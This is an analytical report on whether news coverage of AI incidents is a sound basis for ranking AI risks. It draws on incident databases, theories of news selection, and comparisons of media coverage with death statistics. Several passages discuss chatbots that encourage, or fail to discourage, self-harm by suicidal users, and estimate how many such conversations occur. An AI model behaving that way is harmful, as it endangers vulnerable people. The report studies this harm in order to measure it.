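# Press salience as a ground truth for prioritising AI risks

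## What press salience is and what it could be used for

Press salience is how much attention news outlets give a subject, usually measured as a number or share of articles. It matters for AI because few laws require anyone to report harm caused by AI systems, so much of what researchers and governments know about that harm comes from the news. The question is whether how much coverage a risk gets is a sound measure of how much priority it deserves.

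A count of news stories can come to be treated as a measure of danger. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists among its main takeaways that responsible AI "is not keeping pace with AI capability". Part of the evidence is that documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system plays a part in actual or alleged harm. The figures come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which human editors compile mostly from news articles that people submit. The United Nations University repeated the rise as a sign that trust in AI lags behind its test scores. Some months earlier, Booth (2026) had used the same database for a TIME magazine article titled *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, although Booth describes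 the database as a "repository of media reports".

*AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, an article on the trade site Help Net Security, instead attributes the same increase to the wider presence of AI systems in everyday settings. This is consistent with Stanford HAI's own figures, which show that 88% of organisations now use AI and that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. The total number of incidents is not enough to tell whether it rose 55% because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists write about it more.

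In this report, a hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not it has done so. A chatbot that sometimes encourages suicidal users is a hazard even before anyone acts on its words. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses the word more narrowly, for an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Exposure is the number of people, uses or decisions through which a harm could occur. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "the opportunity for harm to occur".

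Ground truth is the reference that people treat as correct when they check a measurement or a model. When an engineer tests a spam filter on messages that people have sorted by hand, the hand sorting is the ground truth, and every disagreement counts as the filter's mistake. If press salience were the ground truth for AI risk, a regulator who put a little-covered risk first would be counted as wrong. Researchers who work with news usually claim much less. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, call news a "supplementary source" for assessing risk, and the OECD calls publicly reported incidents a useful starting point that probably covers only a subset of the total.

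### How researchers measure salience

The simplest measure of press salience is a count of articles, but the count depends on many earlier choices. Allaham and colleagues began with 921,057 links to online articles from outlets in six countries, found with 40 AI-related keywords. Keeping only links to a curated list of news sites left 178,172. They could download 31,252 of those articles, because the rest were no longer available or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. A language model classified 20,935 of the downloaded articles as describing some effect of AI on people or society. A different keyword list or a budget for subscriptions would have changed the total.

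A subject's share of coverage is the number of articles on it divided by the number of articles in the set. The share can fall while the number of articles on the subject rises. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the AIID's entries into categories, the proportion of incidents that stem from a system's lack of capability or robustness has dropped every year since 2021. Such failures may not have become rarer, even in the news. The total number of incidents rose from 233 to 362 in a single year, so a category's share would have had to shrink by about 36% that year before its count fell.

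Prominence is a third measure. It gives more weight to a front-page story than to a paragraph on an inside page, and may also account for headlines, length or airtime. By this measure, one long investigation can outrank twenty short agency reports. The unit of counting also matters. The OECD's monitor, known as AIM, groups articles about the same event and counts events. A lawsuit that generates 500 articles adds 500 to an article count but one to an event count.

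The right measure depends on the purpose. Counting events is better for estimating how often something happens, because repeated coverage of one lawsuit doesn't mean more people were harmed. Repetition and front-page placement do matter in a study of what readers are likely to notice.

### Four uses of coverage

People can use news coverage of AI to discover that a harm exists, to derive the categories of a taxonomy, to estimate how often a harm occurs, or to rank harms for attention or funding. Each use requires more of the data than the one before.

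One accurate news story is enough to identify a real risk, even if many similar cases go unnoticed. Allaham and colleagues cite the child benefit scandal in the Netherlands and COMPAS, an American algorithm for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, as cases that investigative journalists helped expose. Journalists do not answer to the companies they investigate, so they can publish findings that a company would rather leave out of its own reports.

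Building a harm taxonomy, a set of categories for sorting harms, from news coverage requires at least one story about each kind of harm. The number of stories beyond that matters little, since three articles justify a category as well as three thousand do. But a kind of harm that the press never covers gets no category, so anyone who later uses the taxonomy will have nowhere to put new cases of it. Allaham and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their categories from the MIT Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier taxonomies, rather than from the news.

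To estimate the frequency of harms from news coverage, a researcher needs to know how the number of stories relates to the number of harms. Without that, news gives only a minimum, which is useful but may be far below the real figure. Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases in the same way, because the true amount of harm cannot be smaller than the recorded amount if the records are accurate.

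Ranking risks is the most demanding use. It requires frequencies for many different harms on a common scale, a judgement of how severe each one is, and some idea of what extra attention or money would achieve. It also has to include harms that have not happened yet. Newspapers write about those too, but there are no incidents to count, so the number of articles can only indicate how much people discuss the possibility.

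Several AI products already draw on news, including two incident databases, the AIID and the OECD's AIM. The MIT AI Risk Initiative builds its tracker on the AIID and presents it on a page titled *How is AI harming us?*, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts the AIID's yearly totals. Researchers have also used news articles to build harm taxonomies and safety tests and to fine-tune language models.

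### Harm and public concern

Press coverage might be a guide to how much harm AI systems do, meaning how many people they injure, defraud or treat unfairly, and how badly. It might instead be a guide to public concern, meaning what people worry about and want someone to deal with. Coverage can be a poor measure of harm and still be informative about concern. If a fatal driverless car crash fills the front pages for a week, the coverage reveals little about how often such cars kill people, but it gives a transport minister a fair idea of which questions to expect.

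Public concern about AI has consequences of its own because, as Allaham and colleagues note, citizens affect AI both as consumers, who decide whether to use it, and as voters, who influence how governments regulate it. They also describe the news media as agenda-setters, meaning that people come to see the subjects that the press covers heavily as important.

This makes coverage a plausible indicator of concern. But if a survey finds that people most fear the AI risks with the most coverage, and the coverage caused that fear, the survey adds no independent evidence about harm. Coverage and concern can also differ, since readers may be indifferent to a story that editors promoted heavily.

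The number of articles about a risk does not measure how dangerous it is. Someone could accept this and still argue that a democratic government should spend money where the public is worried. Press coverage would then deserve some weight in setting priorities, even when it is wrong about harm.

### What a count of reports contains

For coverage as a measure of harm, the central difficulty fits in one line:

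**reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability**

Reporting probability is the chance that a harm which has occurred appears in the news or in a database. Mengesha and colleagues identify it as one of the three factors that raw incident counts mix together. The equation holds exactly when each harm produces at most one report and every report describes a real harm. Duplicates and false stories add further error.

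The following figures are invented. In the first year, a chatbot holds 10 million conversations and 20 incidents reach the news. In the second year, the number of reported incidents triples to 60. The table gives three versions of the second year that would all produce the same headline.

| | Conversations | Harms per 100,000 conversations | Total harms | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
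| Year 1 | 10 million | 10 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Year 2: safer chatbot, wider use, more press interest | 40 million | 5 | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| Year 2: more press interest only | 10 million | 10 | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| Year 2: more dangerous chatbot only | 10 million | 30 | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

In the year of wider use, each conversation is half as dangerous as before, but use quadruples, so total harm doubles and a regulator would be wrong to relax. Reports triple because there are more cases and journalists pick up a larger fraction of them. When only press interest changes, harm to users stays the same. Most people probably imagine the last row when they read that incidents have tripled.

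Mengesha and colleagues worked through a real case that resembles the year of wider use. They estimated the number of conversations in which users in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. No public source gives this number, so they combined partial ones. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to estimates of all American chatbot users gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's published evaluations of its models to estimate how often the replies were harmful, which gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled and total harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per conversation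 fell by nearly half.

Over the same two years, individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in the AIID that matched their question rose from two to six, while estimated harm per use fell. Only the directions can be compared, because there are very few cases and they involve people who came to harm, whereas the estimates describe bad conversations.

The fall is less certain than the rise in use. Mengesha and colleagues calculated their harm figure by multiplying the exposure figure by the share of bad replies, so the whole improvement depends on OpenAI's assessment of its own models and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave similarly. In their simulation, which allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, rising exposure with falling harm per use had a weight of 59%, and rising harm per use without falling exposure had a weight of 10%. The trends were too weak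 to classify in the remaining 32%.

### What a sound reference would need

To serve as ground truth for AI risks, a reference would have to cover every kind of harm, count harms in proportion to how often they occur, stay stable over time, and be independent of whatever people check against it.

The most serious fault a taxonomy can have is to omit a kind of harm, and any ranking based on that taxonomy will omit it too. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases built on news to contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic, diffuse or systemic harms. For instance, if people who rely on AI slowly lose skills, there is no date on which a reporter could say it happened.

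Proportion matters most when someone compares one harm with another. If the press reports 20% of cases of one harm and 2% of cases of another, and both get the same number of articles, the second harm is ten times as frequent. Proportion matters less for tracking a single harm over time because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a constant bias cancels out when a researcher compares two periods. The bias does not cancel out between two kinds of harm with different reporting probabilities, so a source that is good enough to show whether deepfake fraud is growing may still be useless for deciding whether it matters more than biased hiring software.

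That cancellation requires both the habits of the press and the record itself to stay stable. Our World in Data warns that the AIID keeps updating its totals, including those for past years. Voice&Data (2026) reported an analysis by the website Cybernews that found 346 incidents in the database for 2025, whereas Stanford HAI gives 362. The gap is small compared with the rise from 233, but it would matter to anyone interpreting a change of a few per cent.

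Two sources can look independent but share an origin. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the chapter of the index behind the opening example, reports a sharp increase in both the AIID and the OECD's AIM, whose monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. Both draw on the news, however, so a surge of press interest in AI would raise both at once. A survey of business leaders in the same chapter comes closer to an independent check, because it counts incidents whether or not a journalist has written about them. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey left out China, and business leaders may know little about harm to people outside their own firms.

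## Theories of why some hazards become news

The probability that a harm is reported depends on how reporters and editors choose stories. Researchers have studied those choices since the 1960s. Their theories imply that some kinds of hazard will get more coverage than their share of harm justifies, and others less.

### News values

News values are the features of an event that make editors more likely to select it. Much later work starts from the list of twelve factors in Galtung and Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965). They derived the list by comparing the world to radio stations all broadcasting at once and asking which signals would make a listener stop turning the dial. They expected eight of the factors to hold in any culture and the other four to matter mainly in what they called the north-western corner of the world.

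Several of the factors bear directly on hazards. *Frequency* is the time an event takes to unfold. A murder fits between two issues of a daily paper, so a reporter can tell the whole story the next morning. A trend that takes ten years goes unreported unless it reaches a climax. Papers ignore the building of a dam, for example, but cover its inauguration. *Unambiguity* favours events with one clear meaning, and *unexpectedness* favours events that are rare or hard to predict. *Personification* favours events that a reporter can present as the doing of particular people. One practical reason is that a story about a person needs only one interview, while a story about a social structure takes many interviews and a good deal of data.

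The best-known factor is negativity. Galtung and Ruge explain it partly by the speed of bad events. A house, for example, takes far longer to build than to burn down. Negativity helps explain why newspapers print so much about harm, but it explains much less about why they prefer one harm to another.

An event scores one point for each factor it has. If it needs six points to be published, 924 combinations of the 12 factors would give it exactly six, so no single factor is necessary and an event that lacks one can make up for it with another. Galtung and Ruge call this complementarity. By the same reasoning, a fault in an obscure company's software would need a worse outcome or a stranger story to make the news than the same fault in a famous company's product.

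They tested parts of the theory on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. As complementarity implies, the lower a person's rank, the more negative the events reported around them tended to be, and the full pattern appeared in six of nine national groups. The results were inconclusive on a similar prediction, that news from distant nations would be more negative.

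All this evidence comes from printed stories, and Galtung and Ruge acknowledged that they had no independent record of what had happened. Ordinary Congolese may have appeared in bad news because editors passed over their good news, or because July 1960 was a terrible month for them. *International News*, a critique in the same journal, faults most tests of the theory for neglecting data from outside the media and adds that the theory as a whole may be impossible to disprove. This is plausible because complementarity allows a supporter to explain any surprising story by whichever factor it does have.

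In *What Is News?* (2001), Harcup and O'Neill tested Galtung and Ruge's list of news values on the main stories in three British newspapers and proposed ten of their own, including celebrity and entertainment. In a second study, also called *What is news?* (2016), they coded 711 lead stories from ten British papers. Bad news appeared in 62% of the stories, surprise in 49% and entertainment in 47%. Magnitude, which covers the number of people involved and the potential impact, is the value closest to what someone ranking risks needs to know. It came seventh of the ten, at 23%.

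Editors may care a lot about scale even though the figure is low, because very large events are rare. If one event in a hundred is large, and 23 lead stories in a hundred are about large events, then editors favour scale heavily. Most lead stories, though, are about events that are not large, so editors must have chosen them for other reasons.

Harcup and O'Neill's final, longer list of fifteen news values adds conflict, drama and striking pictures or sound, among others. Harm caused by software is particularly hard to illustrate, since a wrongly rejected loan application, for example, leaves nothing to photograph.

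Galtung and Ruge wrote that an event either has a news factor or lacks it. Bednarek and Caple (2017), in *Delving into the Discourse*, point out that this treats newsworthiness as something inside the event. Harcup and O'Neill say that it may matter just as much who is choosing, for which audience and with what resources. Even Galtung and Ruge's 1965 list includes a factor unrelated to the event, since an editor whose bulletin is full of foreign news will accept a weaker domestic story for balance. The same harm can therefore be more likely to be reported on one day than on another.

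### Waves of attention

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to most domestic problems passes through five stages. In the first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident of a quick solution. In the third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth, many of them become discouraged or bored. In the last stage, the problem gets occasional bursts of interest, though it often persists.

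Downs thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than by the time it does. If so, a government that ranked problems by coverage would reach many of them late. Problems that have been through the cycle also get more attention on average than those the public has yet to discover. Two equally serious hazards could then differ in coverage for years because only one has ever had a dramatic event.

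Problems that go through Downs's issue-attention cycle tend to hurt a minority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and to lack lasting excitement. Downs explained the last condition by saying that much of the public consumes news as entertainment (quoted in Simonpoli 2023, a student guide to the theory). An automated benefits system that saves taxpayers money but wrongly cuts off a few claimants would meet all three conditions. Under the theory, it would cause a scandal and then be neglected, whether or not the errors stopped. Downs supported the theory with examples from American politics but did not test it systematically.

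Later researchers studied sudden rises in coverage. Vasterman (1995) warned that a burst of news about corruption or flesh-eating viruses need not mean that the problem is getting worse. A decade later Vasterman defined a *media hype* as a news wave that starts with one event and grows through newsrooms' own reactions (recounted in Vasterman's introduction to *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm*). Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014) preferred the term *media storm*, which they identify by the amount of coverage, how sharply it increases and how long it lasts. Their definition does not require judging whether the coverage is excessive.

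*When it Rains, it Pours* (2023), a study of media storms across news outlets, describes two mechanisms that keep a storm going. Once an outlet has covered a subject heavily, its editors see further stories on that subject as more newsworthy, so weaker ones get in. Other outlets also notice the subject's prominence and copy it. Hardy found support for both mechanisms in interviews with sixteen senior editors and news managers, who imitated their direct competitors most. *How a small-scale panic turns into an unstoppable news wave* (Rosa, 2018) describes how national media in Portugal turned a 2005 incident on a beach into a new type of crime, the "mass mugging" already familiar from Brazil. Once the wave was under way, newsrooms tended to dismiss arguments against it.

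The most useful evidence for judging incident counts comes from Kepplinger and Habermeier (1995), whose study Vasterman summarises. They chose earthquakes and major traffic accidents because coverage cannot cause them, and compared the number of stories with the number of events. After one highly visible event, the media reported similar events much more than before. A media storm therefore makes similar events more likely to be reported, even if nothing has changed outside the newsroom.

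No such comparison is possible for many social harms. Vasterman gives the example of child abuse, where a news wave changes what people count as abuse and makes victims and authorities more willing to report it. Similarly, after a widely reported lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide, other bereaved families may look through old conversations and find cases that nobody had connected with a chatbot. The later count would be more complete but harder to compare with the earlier one. Reports of suicides may also trigger others, in which case coverage changes the harm as well as the record of it.

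### How a signal grows or fades

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson et al., 1988) offers a framework to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great concern and serious harm to society. The framework covers the whole route from an accident to public alarm, of which news outlets are only one part.

In an invented example, hospital software ranks emergency patients by urgency, and a patient it ranked near the bottom dies in the waiting room. The death is the event, and the signal is a description of the death together with some idea of what it implies about hospitals or about AI. The hospital, a nurses' union, a local newspaper and a member of parliament each pass on their own version of the signal. Kasperson and colleagues call such people and institutions amplification stations. Vasterman notes that each can increase or reduce the volume of information and change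 its interpretation. The effect depends on how much information there is, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises.

People then act on what they have heard. Patients ask for a human nurse, and the health minister orders a review. Ripple effects are the consequences that spread beyond those directly involved. Other hospitals switch off similar software, its maker loses contracts, and companies with unrelated medical products struggle to get insurance. These losses are real even if the software was safer than the nurses it replaced.

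The signal can also fade, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. If the hospital records the death as a staffing failure and settles with the family confidentially, the story may never reach the newspaper. Indoor radon is a standard example. The gas causes lung cancer, but it is invisible, seeps naturally out of the ground and gives people nobody to blame. The framework implies that hazards will get too little coverage wherever the organisations that hold the information have reasons to keep quiet or cannot recognise the harm.

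Murdock and colleagues (2003), as Vasterman reports, criticise the word "amplification" for suggesting that there is a true level of risk which society then exaggerates. Vasterman sees the same bias in research on moral panics. The objection is stronger for harms that are hard to measure. Officials can roughly count deaths, and researchers can compare the count with coverage, but there is no agreed unit for lost privacy or unfair treatment. It is therefore as hard to support a claim that newspapers give these harms the right amount of space as a claim that they exaggerate them. Anyone who wants to use coverage as a ground truth needs to show that the amount of space is right.

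### Cascades and interested sources

Alarm can also grow with little new evidence. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Each time someone voices concern in public, people have another example to recall, so the concern seems more plausible and more people voice it. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade and define it as "a self-reinforcing process of collective belief formation" (quoted in Vasterman).

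In Kuran and Sunstein's account of cascades, some people adopt a belief because many others seem to hold it, while others keep their doubts private because disagreeing would make them look ignorant or heartless. Their silence makes the belief look more widely shared than it is. A cascade can spread a correct warning as easily as a false one, but the theory predicts too much coverage of hazards that are easy to picture and awkward to question, such as harm to children.

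Activists, companies and officials can start or feed a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call those who do this availability entrepreneurs. Nisbet's (2006) model of how issues rise in the news includes the "media lobbying activities of strategic actors", journalists' need for a narrative and competition from other issues. One example is the campaign over StarLink, a genetically modified maize approved only for animal feed, which campaigners reported finding in taco shells.

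Harcup and O'Neill review research on "news subsidies", the well-prepared press releases and photo opportunities that short-staffed journalists are more likely to turn into stories. Expensive investigations are less likely to appear. News waves can also start without interested sources. In a computer simulation by Waldherr, which Vasterman describes, journalists who reacted to one another produced waves on their own, and adding sources promoting a cause made the waves more frequent, longer and more volatile.

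Press coverage of an AI harm may depend on whether anyone wants to publicise it. Law firms, campaign groups, security companies and AI developers issue statements about AI risks, and each has reason to emphasise some over others. People rejected by a landlord's screening software may have no organisation to represent them and may not know that the software exists. Their cases reach the press only if a journalist takes the time to find them.

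### What a small accident can reveal

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) gives a reason why part of the gap between coverage and harm may be sensible, whereas most of the theories so far treat it as a distortion. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains and learn nothing new from the crash. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause far more, because it may be a warning of worse to come. Slovic calls this the accident's signal value. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to tighter regulation and heavy costs for the nuclear industry.

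An editor who gives more space to an accident with a new machine than to one with an old machine may be choosing the accident from which readers learn more. Suppose two machines each appear to cause one injury per 10,000 uses, but the estimate for the old machine comes from 1,000 injuries in 10 million uses, and the estimate for the new one comes from a single injury in 10,000 uses. If each machine then injures someone on its next use, the estimate for the old machine rises by about 0.1%, while the estimate for the new machine doubles.

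Even after the estimate doubles, the new machine causes only two injuries per 10,000 uses. If people use the old machine a hundred times as often, it still injures fifty times as many people. A safety agency might reasonably send its only team of investigators to the new machine, but it should probably spend its injury-prevention money on the old one first, unless the new machine's use is about to grow or its next failure could be much worse.

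Signal value therefore justifies giving some priority to noticing and investigating an unusual accident, but it does not justify ranking hazards by the number of articles about them. The hundredth article on the same accident adds little information. Editors also respond to surprises whether or not they are informative. Harcup and O'Neill list a piece about giant spiders among the ten British news stories most popular on Facebook in 2014.

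A related defence is that news exists to report change. A newspaper that printed the same annual total of road deaths every morning would be accurate but of no use to readers. This is a good defence of newspapers, but it weakens the case for using them to rank risks. If coverage follows change, little coverage of a hazard means that little about it has changed lately, and the hazard may still be enormous. Daily news is also a poor record of slow change, as the frequency factor implies.

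Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, proposed the formula "risk = hazard + outrage" in the 1980s. Hazard is the probability and size of the physical harm, which is what most people mean by risk. Outrage covers everything else that upsets people about a danger, such as its being imposed on them, falling on them unfairly or being controlled by an organisation they distrust. Many of these complaints are reasonable. An employee whose company secretly uses AI to monitor staff has a grievance even if no other harm follows. On this view, a regulator who ignores public anger ignores part of the risk.

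Even if a regulator accepts the formula, an article count cannot show how much of a story's prominence comes from hazard and how much from outrage. Sandman has put the correlation between how dangerous risks are and how much they upset people at only about 0.2, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Reducing a hazard may require a safer product, while reducing outrage may require an apology, more openness or a right to refuse. Coverage can also create some of the outrage, and that part is not separate evidence that a risk deserves priority. Attenuated hazards like radon, which kill people but cause little outrage, would do badly in any ranking that gave outrage much weight.

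### Predictions

The theories disagree in places, most clearly about novelty. Unexpectedness and signal value favour the first case of a new harm, but during a media storm the tenth case of a familiar harm may get more space than the first case of a new one. The table describes periods between storms and assumes that the harms are otherwise alike, because under complementarity a slow or diffuse harm can make the news if, for instance, a famous company caused it. In the table, "more" and "less" coverage are relative to each harm's share of all harm.

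| Contrast | More coverage expected | Less coverage expected | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden against slow | A driverless car hits a pedestrian | Online information becomes less reliable over several years | A sudden event fits between two editions (Galtung and Ruge) |
| Identifiable victim against diffuse harm | A chatbot encourages a named teenager to self-harm | A pricing system slightly overcharges a million customers | One interview is enough for a story about a person (Galtung and Ruge) |
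| Novel against routine | The first fraud with a cloned voice | The ten-thousandth such fraud | Surprise attracts editors, and a first case carries more information (Slovic) |
| Attributable against ambiguous | A chat log contains the dangerous advice | Software may have contributed to a wrong diagnosis | A clear cause makes a clear story, while doubt lets the signal fade (Kasperson and colleagues) |

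## Coverage compared with death and hazard statistics

Comparing news coverage with death statistics is the clearest test of whether the press favours sudden and surprising harms. In rich countries a doctor or coroner certifies the cause of almost every death, so the statistics are largely independent of the news. Researchers have made this comparison since the 1970s.

### The representation ratio

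The usual method starts with a list of causes of death. For each cause, a researcher works out its share of the articles and its share of the deaths on the list, and divides the first by the second:

**representation ratio = share of coverage ÷ share of deaths**

A ratio of 1 means coverage is proportional to deaths. A cause with a ratio of 5 gets five times its proportional coverage, and one with a ratio of 0.2 gets a fifth.

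Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) applies this method to the United States in 2023. The list consists of the twelve leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which the study added because they get a lot of media attention. Together these fifteen causes killed about 2.35 million people, 76% of all Americans who died that year. The study counted articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the website of Fox News. These are the New York Times figures for five of the causes:

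| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of coverage | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 0.15 |
| Accidents (without overdoses) | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| Homicide | under 1% | about 40% | 43 |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | about 12% | 18,240 |

Cancer received 4.1% of the coverage but caused 27% of the deaths, a ratio of 0.15, so the paper gave it less than a sixth of its proportional coverage. The coverage shares for homicide and terrorism are approximate because they are calculated by multiplying each cause's share of deaths by its ratio of coverage to deaths. Terrorism, for example, killed 16 people, or about 0.0007% of the 2.35 million who died, and 18,240 times that share is about 12%.

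Coverage was similar across the three outlets despite their very different politics, though Fox News mentioned homicide somewhat more often and the New York Times mentioned terrorism somewhat more often. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025), a note on the study's method, describes the same searches repeated on more than 200 American news sources. The shares were similar, with more cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less terrorism. The imbalance is therefore not limited to one newsroom, and agreement between outlets is not evidence that their coverage is accurate.

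Only a rare cause can have a very high ratio of share of coverage to share of deaths. No cause can take more than 100% of coverage, so heart disease, with 29% of deaths, could never exceed 3.4, while terrorism could reach about 147,000. The ratios also depend on which other causes are on the list. Without homicide and terrorism, the same heart disease articles would have made up about 6% of coverage instead of 2.8%, and the ratio for heart disease would have doubled to 0.2. The other causes on the list don't affect a direct comparison between two causes. Per death, homicide got roughly 450 times as much coverage in the New York Times as heart disease.

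### Earlier comparisons

*Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (Combs and Slovic, 1979) compared death statistics with articles in two American local newspapers, one on each coast. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. Diseases killed nearly 100 times as many people as homicide, but homicide got about three times as many articles. Homicide therefore got around 300 times as much coverage per death as disease, not far from the New York Times figure for heart disease more than forty years later.

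Frost, Frank and Maibach (1997), in *Relative risk in the news media*, measured the amount of text instead of the number of articles in samples of national print media over one year. Coverage of every cause of death they tested was significantly out of proportion to the number of deaths. Tobacco got 23% of the text proportionate to its deaths, and heart disease got 33%. Illegal drugs got 17.4 times the proportionate amount, motor vehicles 12.8 times and toxic agents 10.7 times.

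*Network Evening News Coverage of Environmental Risk* (Greenberg, Sachsman and colleagues, 1989) examined 564 stories about man-made environmental risks that ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast between January 1984 and February 1986. It found little relationship between the amount of coverage and the risk to public health. The networks seemed to choose stories by the usual news values and by how good the pictures were. Coverage of sudden accidents peaked on the second day, with film of the damage, while the networks covered chronic risks only after a new scientific finding, lawsuit or political decision.

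Singer and Endreny, in *Reporting on Risk*, also found "essentially no relationship" between hazards as news topics and as causes of death. But the number of stories about each hazard in 1960 correlated substantially with the number in 1984, so editors' sense of what is newsworthy seems to be quite stable.

Bomlitz and Brezis (2008), in *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media*, found that deadlier health hazards almost always got less coverage. They counted American newspaper, television and radio reports from 2003 on SARS, bioterrorism, West Nile fever, AIDS, smoking and physical inactivity. For each search, they read at least 400 reports to estimate the share that was relevant and adjusted the count accordingly. SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen Americans but generated over 100,000 reports, while smoking and physical inactivity killed almost 800,000 a year and generated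 far fewer. The correlation between reports and deaths was −0.93.

The correlation is this strong largely because Bomlitz and Brezis chose to compare new threats with familiar causes of death, as they acknowledge. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) compared deaths in 2017 with average coverage over the 2010s for ten broader causes, such as tobacco, poor diet, firearms and motor vehicles. The rank correlation was −0.02 in one news database and 0.18 in another, which is close to no relationship. Poor diet was both the deadliest cause and the most covered. Tobacco killed about 440,000 people and motor vehicles about 30,000, but motor vehicles had nearly six times as many mentions as tobacco in the first database.

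*Comparing Frequency of Online News Coverage, Worldwide Mortality and Perceived Risk* (Villar and Zamith, 2011) found that coverage does follow deaths. It searched CNN, MSNBC and the Washington Post for eleven causes of death between June 2009 and June 2010. The ranking by number of articles correlated with the ranking by worldwide deaths at 0.73. Nine of the eleven causes were conventional, and anthrax, one of the two added because of past publicity, got hardly any coverage that year. The list therefore contained few of the causes whose coverage differs most from their death tolls.

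A rank correlation can also be high when coverage is far out of proportion to deaths. If three hazards kill 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people and get 10, 11 and 12 articles, the rankings match perfectly, but the least deadly hazard has a representation ratio of about 34 and the deadliest 0.4. In Villar and Zamith's data, heart disease, cancer and unintentional injuries caused 80% of the deaths, while intentional injuries, HIV/AIDS and cancer took 74% of the articles. Coverage like this could help someone rank hazards roughly, but not decide how much money each should get.

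### Comparing events of one kind

The main evidence in the press's favour comes from studying events instead of causes of death. *Media Coverage of Hazard Events* (Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues, 1996) tested what predicted the amount of coverage in a systematic sample of 128 hazard events. It found significant effects only for objective measures, such as the number of casualties and the level of damage, and not for how emotional the facts of an event were. The full stories were also, on the whole, less emotional than bare factual summaries, even for nuclear and toxic hazards. In *Media underplay technology hazards*, a magazine summary of the research, Freudenburg called the result "contrary to our expectations".

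This is compatible with the death studies. Suppose a newspaper publishes 5 articles about a train crash that kills one person, 20 about a crash that kills 10, and 60 about a crash that kills 50. Across these crashes, coverage rises with deaths. Over the same period, heart disease kills 60,000 of the paper's potential readers and gets 200 articles. The crashes kill 61 people and get 85 articles, so coverage per death is more than 400 times as high for the crashes as for heart disease.

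A sample of hazard events excludes heart disease, because it kills people one at a time and its deaths don't form distinct events. Such a sample therefore leaves out the harms that the press neglects most. Even among the invented crashes, coverage is not proportional to deaths, since the smallest crash gets 5 articles per death and the largest gets 1.2. A significant effect of casualties means that worse events tend to get more coverage, which is a weaker claim than proportionality.

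For setting priorities, news coverage is more useful for comparing events of the same kind than for comparing different kinds of hazard. If one plane crash gets much more coverage than another, that is some evidence that it was worse. But the fact that plane crashes get more coverage than strokes is almost no evidence about which kills more people.

A third comparison follows each cause over time, which should cancel out any constant bias. In *Death in the news*, Isch describes a study that compared monthly deaths from fourteen risks between 1999 and 2020 with articles from several major American publishers. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease followed a similar trend to deaths, but coverage of cancer did not. Across all fourteen risks, changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. This may be partly because deaths from most chronic diseases change slowly, which leaves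 little for coverage to follow. Still, the result suggests that trends in press coverage are a poor guide to trends in harm.

### Keywords and mentions

An article can mention a cause of death without being about it. Obituaries, for example, often name cancer without discussing it further. To exclude such cases, Acisu counted only articles with several mentions, which often cut the number by half or more. The shares of several neglected diseases then fell further. COVID-19 had the largest drop, because many articles mentioned the pandemic once while discussing schools or the economy. Similarly, an article about a technology may contain nothing about its dangers. Singer and Endreny found that before the Challenger exploded, many stories about the space shuttle did not mention risk.

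The choice of search terms can favour one cause over another. The homicide search included "shooting", "assault" and "killing", so reports of wars or of attacks that killed nobody could match it. The accident search covered crashes, fires and drowning but had no term for falls, which are included in the death figures and kill tens of thousands of mostly older Americans every year. The seemingly balanced ratio of 1.2 for accidents may therefore combine a lot of coverage of crashes with very little of falls.

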